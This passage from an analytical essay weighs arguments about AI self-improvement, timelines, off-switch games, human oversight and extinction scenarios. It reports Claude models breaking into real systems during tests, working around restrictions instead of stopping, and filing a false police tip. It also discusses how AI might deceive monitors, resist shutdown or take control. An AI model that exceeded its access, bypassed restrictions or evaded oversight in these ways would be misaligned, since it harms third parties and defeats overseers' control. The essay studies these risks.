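Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build better AI. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi argued that sixty years had produced "exactly zero instances" of it. He wrote that people had conceived every major design advance from 2023 to 2025, and that attempts to make systems improve themselves had stalled after one or two rounds. Progress was also getting more expensive. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

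No intelligence explosion had occurred, but El Louadi's figures don't show that progress was slowing. MMLU has a maximum of 100 points, so a model that scores 90 cannot gain another 16, however much it improves. His main chart has a worse flaw. It shows smooth progress with no upward bend, but El Louadi calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a formula that links computing power to prediction error, not from test results. Both are smooth, so the line could not have bent whatever the models did.

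The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weak evidence against one. The fact that something hasn't happened is evidence against it only if it would have been expected by then. For nearly all of that time no machine could do any AI research, so people who believed in an intelligence explosion didn't expect one yet.

Other critics say that the literature on the danger is poor. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found 233 entries in two databases of peer-reviewed work and read the 81 papers left after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. They found bold claims with little support, and much speculation about when a catastrophe might come. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states, though the argument for worry does not depend on these. The complaints about the scholarship are fair, but they are weak evidence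 that the danger does not exist. The search also dates from September 2024 and excluded the books, blogs and reports where much of the debate takes place. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an illusion that distracts from the real work of governing digital technology.

In a 2024 article for Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy Lee said that AI self-improvement had already begun and was rather dull. He counted more than 30 places where Meta had used its Llama models to filter or generate training data for the next Llama. Yet the number of people credited had grown from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1, because the systems had become so complex. Lee expected AI to write perhaps 95 percent of the code for new models within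 a few years. He did not expect a sudden change when it took over the rest, because it would already be doing most of the work.

This last step in the argument is doubtful, because automation can advance gradually while the pace of work rises steeply near the end. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work. If AI does half of it instantly, people need 50 days and the project goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent, they need 10 days and it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent it goes a hundred times as fast. Going from 90 to 99 percent speeds up the work more than all the earlier automation combined. In practice, experiments also take time to run, which would limit the gain well before it reached a hundredfold.

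### Faster progress at Anthropic

In 2026 outsiders got a first look at how far this process had gone, when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

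Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

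Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the work. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Well-informed people had also not expected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, because the acceleration is clear only in the unreleased ones.

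Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of AI progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, better methods have to contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. But finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model economists often use, if the two matter equally, tripling the output by increasing labour alone takes nine times the labour.

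Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that labour would have to be sped up four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easiest discoveries being made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. But because of the squaring, the labour estimate is very sensitive to the assumed rate of overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give 1.8 for methods and about 3.2 for labour. An earlier calculation by Kwa (2026), also of METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code was as good as before, he concluded that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

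El Louadi's claim that progress is not accelerating is therefore out of date, at least for one leading company. His claim that no system improves itself without human help still held in November 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lee's view that the process would be gradual and still involve people has held up well, except for his expectation that the future would look a lot like the past.

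It is still unclear whether the acceleration will sustain itself. Suppose each improvement makes research 20 percent faster, but the next improvement takes 10 percent more work to find. The time between improvements then shrinks by about 8 percent each round, and progress keeps speeding up. If the next improvement takes 30 percent more work instead, the time grows by about 8 percent each round, and progress slows. METR's estimate cannot show which is happening, because it measures the pace over a single year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

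Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which Cotra summarises as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it comes from a company whose investors like fast progress. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the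 catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### AI as a normal technology

The most thorough case against expecting superintelligence soon is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their argument allows for fast progress in the laboratory. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that by "normal" they meant a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car or the internet, not an unimportant one. They have since published follow-up essays in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, and plan a book for 2027. The AI Futures Project has answered the essay thesis by thesis.

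Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a technology changes the world only as it spreads, which takes much longer than inventing it. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (an invention), a legal research tool that uses it (an innovation) and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor look at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because mistakes can do so much harm. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. Although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

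The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters, not the most careful, set the pace. It cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Its argument depends most on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military, and Narayanan and Kapoor expressly leave military AI out of their analysis. Both sides can be right, because they are considering different adopters. Caution in hospitals delays whatever harm AI might do there, but it does not slow a company that uses its own models to build the next ones, which is the use METR studied.

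In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor added an argument about reliability. A paper they wrote with others proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability is lagging behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). If an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37 percent (0.99^100). A bank would not let such an agent run its payments. But if a failed attempt does no harm and a computer can recognise success, ten attempts give about a 99 percent chance that at least one works. This may be why AI can solve famous mathematical problems and still spread slowly in ordinary business. Breaking into computers also often allows repeated attempts, so an unreliable agent may still succeed at it.

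Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are speed limits on learning anything that requires contact with the world. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process, but it took over two decades because a car that is still learning can kill people. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict. Kelly made the same point when he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He wrote that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without many experiments.

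The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently from its experience could too. This reply is weak because, as the reader who commented on the post objected, teenagers may be reusing abilities that humans evolved long before those teenagers sat in a car. Better learning also does not shorten a drug trial in which doctors have to wait two years to see who falls ill. These speed limits are real, but they matter least in programming, hacking and much of AI research, where experiments run on computers. A system could become dangerous in those fields long before it could cure a disease.

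Narayanan and Kapoor are less definite about AI research itself. They note that scientists herd around popular ideas, and that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields with more papers. They expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". METR's estimate favours the AI Futures Project's view of how fast progress will be, although one doubling does not show how far that progress will go.

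Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's estimate and keep most of their argument, because they hold that risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. The events of summer 2026 count against this view. Some of the models that broke into real computer systems were still being tested at the time, so slow adoption by customers would not have stopped them.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also express scepticism about superintelligence. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters rather than intelligence, and that people gain power from their tools. In many tasks, people may already be close to the best possible performance. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, even the best possible forecaster can call only about 70 percent of the tosses correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained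 people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

They deserve credit for making a prediction that could be proven wrong. The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting is a good example, but doubts that the limit on forecasting skill lies exactly at the present human level. Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting systematically in the 1980s and later found amateurs who beat the professionals, and teams with better methods then did better still. Persuasion matters more to the danger than forecasting elections does, because a system could use it on the people who supervise it. But even if AI never excelled at forecasting or persuasion, it could still be far better than people at finding weaknesses in software.

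Narayanan and Kapoor think that audits, monitoring and ordinary security can keep AI under control without a guarantee that it has the right aims. The AI Futures Project agrees about systems near the human level but disagrees about much more capable ones. It compares relying on these measures against those systems to relying on a good password against the Israeli secret service. This reply matters only if such systems are built, so it depends on the earlier arguments about progress.

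They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. They say nuclear war is different because its probability reflects real randomness. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more.

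The distinction is shaky, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no set of similar past events supports a precise figure for AI catastrophe, and that policy should not rest on one. Their own example shows that a speculative risk can still deserve attention, since astronomers kept measuring when they were uncertain about the asteroid YR4.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts made in late 2026 differ by more than a decade. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, the news site Digg reported. The Free Press Journal reported in October that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for the full automation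 of work. Erdil also saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

These people are predicting different things. Legg's "minimal" AGI is a lower bar than the full AGI Hassabis has in mind. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, so the argument about slow diffusion applies to it. Legg and Hassabis could therefore be right about AGI while Erdil is right about the economy. Legg and Hassabis also lead a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them both inside knowledge and a reason for optimism.

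These forecasts can't show that superintelligence is coming, but they show that someone can doubt a short timeline without being confident in a long one. Erdil expects full automation to take much longer than many people in the industry do, but still gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years.

### What a distant date changes

If superintelligence arrives in 2060 instead of 2030, people have thirty more years to learn how to control it, but this lowers the risk only if they use the time. Many people alive today would still be alive in 2060. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to antibiotic resistance, where doctors now wish their predecessors had prescribed antibiotics more sparingly decades ago.

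Uncertainty about the date also matters, because "probably not before 2040" does not by itself make the chance of catastrophe small. If someone accepts Erdil's 20 percent and assumes that one in ten such explosions would end in catastrophe, a figure invented for this example, the combined chance is 2 percent. That is the same as the chance in early 2025 that YR4 would hit Earth, and that asteroid was far too small to end humanity. With one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the combined chance is 0.02 percent.

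Part of the worry would remain even if superintelligence were proved impossible. Machines that only matched the best human experts could work many times faster, and a company could run huge numbers of copies. People could also misuse less capable machines or gradually hand decisions over to them.

Still, the sceptics are right that the date should affect what governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have made useful preparations for an industrial world, but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. Detailed rules for a machine fifty years away would probably regulate the wrong thing. Research into how to control AI, and inspectors who understand it, would be useful on almost any timetable, and both take years to build up. The two camps already support requiring companies to be open about their systems and report incidents,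 protecting whistleblowers, and cooperating internationally.

They disagree about measures with serious immediate drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organizations, because this concentrates power and makes society less resilient. If dangerous systems are decades away, such restrictions could do harm for decades before they did any good. If Legg is roughly right, governments that wait for clearer evidence may have only a year or two to act on it.

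## The claim that people could always stop it

Many people who accept that superintelligence may come still expect to stay in charge of it, because they think someone could always cut the power. The idea dates back to at least 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing imagined in a radio lecture that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016). Turing said that people should still feel greatly humbled.

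Swoboda and colleagues collect some modern versions. Steven Pinker wrote that there is a straightforward way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer: "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out, and then turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because people could misuse it.)

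Other critics doubt that matters would ever get that far. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which machines did not go through, and that good AI systems would keep bad ones in check. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI cannot run without human industry. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says nobody has explained how even a superintelligence would manage to kill everyone.

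These objections are stronger together. For everyone to die, developers would have to build the machine despite the warnings. It would then have to acquire aims that conflict with people's, get past its overseers and other AI systems, keep itself supplied, and reach people on every continent.

### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda and colleagues turn this line of thought into a formal argument with three premises.

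1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several distinct checkpoints.

2. These include building it in the first place, giving up control over the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the moment when people could still shut it down.

3. At any checkpoint they encounter, people have an opportunity to intervene.

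The conclusion that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions at these points follows from the premises. But being able to prevent it doesn't mean they will, just as most smokers are able to stop smoking but many don't.

The second premise is doubtful in some cases. A system that broke into a weapons facility, for example, would not need anyone to grant it access. But the argument depends mostly on the third premise. An opportunity to intervene helps only if people recognise it, agree to use it and then succeed.

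Having five checkpoints is reassuring if they fail independently. If each had a 30 percent chance of failing, all five would fail about once in 400 cases (0.3^5 = 0.0024). But one cause could defeat several of them. If there were a 10 percent chance that a system could deceive its overseers at every checkpoint, the risk of all the checkpoints failing would be at least 10 percent, however many there were.

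Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and they have little faith in the later ones. They think that before anyone tried to switch it off, a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, sway people with persuasive posts and deepfakes, hack into military networks, and copy itself onto many machines.

Most of these replies assume the powers in dispute. Swoboda and colleagues derive them from the definition of superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion. A sceptic who grants superintelligence for the sake of argument, as in the checkpoints argument, must grant those abilities too. But the definition only compares the machine with people, and a machine could be much better than people at planning and persuasion without being able to do everything these replies assume. Markets may be too unpredictable for anyone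 to beat by much, and a guard with strict orders may not listen to anybody.

Some replies to this claim assume less than others. Breaking into computers does not take a superintelligence, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. Hiding copies is difficult because a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware, and the owners of that hardware might notice. The reply that assumes least is that society could come to depend on AI. If power grids, banks and communication networks relied on an AI system, shutting it down would do great damage even if the system did nothing to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues imagine a superintelligence embedding itself in this way, but customers could create the same dependence by buying a useful product.

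Swoboda and colleagues find the early checkpoint, the decision not to build a superintelligence, more promising. It works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could build it holds back. Both conditions are doubtful, even without a superhumanly cunning AI. Large models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and researchers who study the inside of a network can reach plausible but wrong explanations. Without agreement on whether a new model is dangerous, companies with money at stake can play the danger down.

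The people who are most afraid of AI want roughly what Pinker recommends. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the worry from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert extinction. Pinker offers his advice, "don't build one," as a reason to be calm, but somebody has to carry it out, and several companies are trying to build one.

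### Whether a machine would resist

LeCun is right that intelligence does not bring a wish to rule, since many brilliant people have no interest in power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a related view, that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. They counter it with Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which repeats the argument about instrumental goals.

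However, Russell's argument applies only to a machine that pursues some future result. The Argument points out that Yudkowsky and Soares rely here on the premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to develop and pursue long-term goals, and that they barely defend it. Bensinger and colleagues likewise think a superintelligence would very likely show goal-oriented behaviour.

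Commercial demand gives this premise some support, because customers want agents that can work towards a goal for hours or days. But an agent that keeps working on a programming task until the tests pass is very different from one that protects a goal of its own for years. Even so, neither LeCun's point about evolution nor Andreessen's rules out an agent getting around a person with an off switch.

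### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked under what conditions a machine would leave its off switch alone. They modelled the question as a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first and is considering some action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

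Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent chance to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance to it being worth −10. The human knows which value is true and decides correctly.

| The robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

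Waiting is best for the robot, because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. It leaves the switch alone because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 on average and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to act.

The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the less it gains by waiting for the human to decide. If it is 99 percent sure, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If it is certain, both are worth 10. But if the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, the certain robot does worse by waiting, which is then worth 9, while acting is still worth 10.

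In this example the unsure robot should wait only if the human's chance of error is smaller than its own. At 60 percent confidence it should accept a human who is wrong up to 40 percent of the time, but at 95 percent confidence only one who is wrong up to 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

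The result is encouraging because it describes a machine that has its own reasons to accept correction. But it also shows that a robot that is certain and mistaken acts just like one that is right, so the switch is least secure when people most need it. An AI also has less reason to listen to people as it gets better at judging what they want.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code scores +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes version 1.0 (−5), and code for 1.0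 fails harmlessly on version 2.0 (−1).

If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The average over all cases is then 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So under the best plan the AI acts without asking in half of all cases, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often.

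This is not yet a danger, since the person in the example is better off with an AI that sometimes doesn't ask. If the AI could pass on everything it knew, it could leave every decision to the person without making the person worse off. But a very capable AI might know far more than it could explain, and good aims would then not guarantee that it left the switch alone.

Both games also assume that the machine aims to serve the human, which people worried about misalignment doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

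### Whether people would notice

When Schmidt asked his question in 2016, he assumed that people would notice the trouble beforehand. That assumption can be checked against four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of the cases in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. The search missed some records, and the company did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August.

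Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review just the flagged records.

These incidents are weak evidence about whether AI would hide from its overseers, because Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The incidents do show that people can overlook an AI's intrusion into real systems for about seven months even when nobody is trying to conceal it.

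A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases, in which Claude had done things it should not have on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

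None of these models was acting to keep itself running, and people could stop the behaviour once they knew about it. This supports Schmidt's view for present systems. He was less right that people would notice, because agents now produce far more activity than people can review.

The search of the 481 million records is also an example of what LeCun has in mind, one AI checking the work of another. Something like this will be necessary, since only software can read that much. It works if the checking system is reliable, is at least as capable as the system it checks, and does not share that system's weaknesses. A model that reviews records from its own model family may share those weaknesses. The search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring but does not show how many unknown ones it missed.

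METR published an outside assessment on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

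METR's judgement is good news about the models of July 2026. But limited capability is the one protection that the companies are working to remove, by making models more capable, and METR's other work suggests that Anthropic is doing so faster than before.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* two days after Coxon resigned, when Coxon had just told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every person. He says he has never seen anyone do so with "nuance and sophistication". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds this part of it weak, and he complains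 that people who in effect predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

This objection is narrower than the headline suggests, because Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes another post in which he called Coxon's account exaggerated about the near future but plausible as a first-hand view of how two leading companies think.

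Marcus is right that people who predict extinction ought to explain how it would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the day after Coxon's posts, gave the two usual answers, misuse and loss of control. Marcus's question is about loss of control. Lawfare's review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book also treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question.

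Risk researchers often answer this claim with a chess analogy, in which someone playing a much stronger opponent can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, replies that the physical world is not a chessboard. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible, but he disputes the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills everyone by 2030 because people stand in the way of its factories and solar panels. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being caught.

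Kaveh's argument is more convincing here. The chess comparison shows that a person may be unable to foresee how a stronger opponent will win, but it assumes that a winning move exists. Chess players can see the whole board, the rules are fixed, and the result depends only on thinking. Plans in the world also depend on physical steps that take time, such as a ship's voyage across an ocean, which takes weeks however clever the owner is. Still, such delays are mainly an argument against a date as early as 2030.

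The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that AI is not a conclusive extinction threat in any scenario, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered.

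The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. But the team considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, limited mainly by the communities that would isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, though a deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could. They judged extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible.

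According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people. He adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

Richards and colleagues emphasise the fourth requirement. Mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables all depend on human labour. They argue that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and preserve humanity, which it would need much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. Full automation would require robots far better than today's, and every step towards it would give people another chance to intervene.

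AI's dependence on human workers is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against loss of control, because a machine that needs workers does not need them to be free. People depend on plants, yet they have cleared a great deal of forest. An AI could also pay or trick people into doing what it needed. Richards and colleagues consider this possibility and recommend the kind of training that already teaches people to spot fraudulent emails. Such training is useful, but it may not protect people against a superhuman manipulator. The dependence also protects people only while it lasts, and companies have strong reasons to automate mines and factories if they can.

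Humanity's numbers and spread also protect it. The Conversation notes that humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal, and that widespread species survive catastrophes better. But this pattern comes from disasters such as asteroid impacts, which do not target survivors as an AI could.

Vermeer's first requirement, that an AI must aim at extinction, is open to doubt. The usual argument for worry involves an AI that takes the resources people need to live, without aiming at extinction. Richards and colleagues themselves mention that the spread of plants, which had no such aim, probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere.

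Conquerors have rarely needed to kill a whole population to rule it. If an AI system first gained lasting control over the world's armies and industry, it could take centuries over anything that followed, so the difficulty of killing eight billion people quickly would not protect them. The more important question is whether any AI could gain that kind of control, which the RAND team did not set out to answer.

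### What commercial pressure does to the choice to stop

Pinker and Schmidt both assume that whoever controls the machine would choose to stop it. That assumption had one rough test in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Institute, report that no leading AI company joined. They infer that companies which would not pause while profits were still small are very unlikely to do so when the stakes are highest. This goes a little too far. Few people thought the models of 2023 could escape control, so the companies' refusal to pause then is only weak evidence that they would refuse to stop if the danger were obvious.

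But the danger may never be obvious, and then a company and the public can have good reasons to choose differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning sign has a 5 percent chance of being real and a pause would cost the company $1 billion. If the danger is real, carrying on would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. The company's expected loss from carrying on is $500 million, so ignoring the warning is cheaper for it than pausing, but everyone else's expected loss is $50 billion. Competition gives the company even less reason to pause, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals and removes little of the danger if they carry on.

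The same pressure affects how companies design their systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if a machine is made more uncertain than the evidence warrants, it defers to people more but can produce less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Customers buy agents so that they don't have to approve every step. An agent that keeps asking for permission is safer but less useful, and a competitor can sell one that asks less often.

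Marcus doubts that AI will cause extinction, but he finds it terrifying that people at AI companies have persuaded themselves to build something they consider dangerous. He quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Amodei's call for slower development may well have been sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so first.

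A government can order all the companies in its territory to stop at once, which solves this problem within one country. The problem remains between countries, because a government afraid of falling behind China is in much the same position as a company afraid of falling behind a rival.

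## The claim that the alarm is a distraction or a sales pitch

When a company warns that its product could kill everyone but keeps selling it, many people conclude that the warning is a sales pitch. Other critics think the warnings are sincere but draw attention away from the damage AI does now. Some compare the worried researchers to a sect, and some say the real danger is foolish or malicious people. Critics often make several of these complaints in one article, although the complaints don't fit together well, since someone who sincerely believes a warning isn't making it as a marketing stunt. A warning can also be correct even if it is good advertising.

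### Attention to present harms

Timnit Gebru, a critic of the big AI companies, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who put large sums into such companies, Swoboda and colleagues report. Nick Clegg, an unlikely ally of hers, said while at Meta that AI's current problems deserve people's full attention, and the editors of *Nature* made the same case in June 2023. These critics are concerned about harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child pornography.

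Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more careful version of this claim in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but think that centering the debate on extremes such as superintelligence weakens the analysis and makes AI harder to govern.

Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from today's real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

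| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
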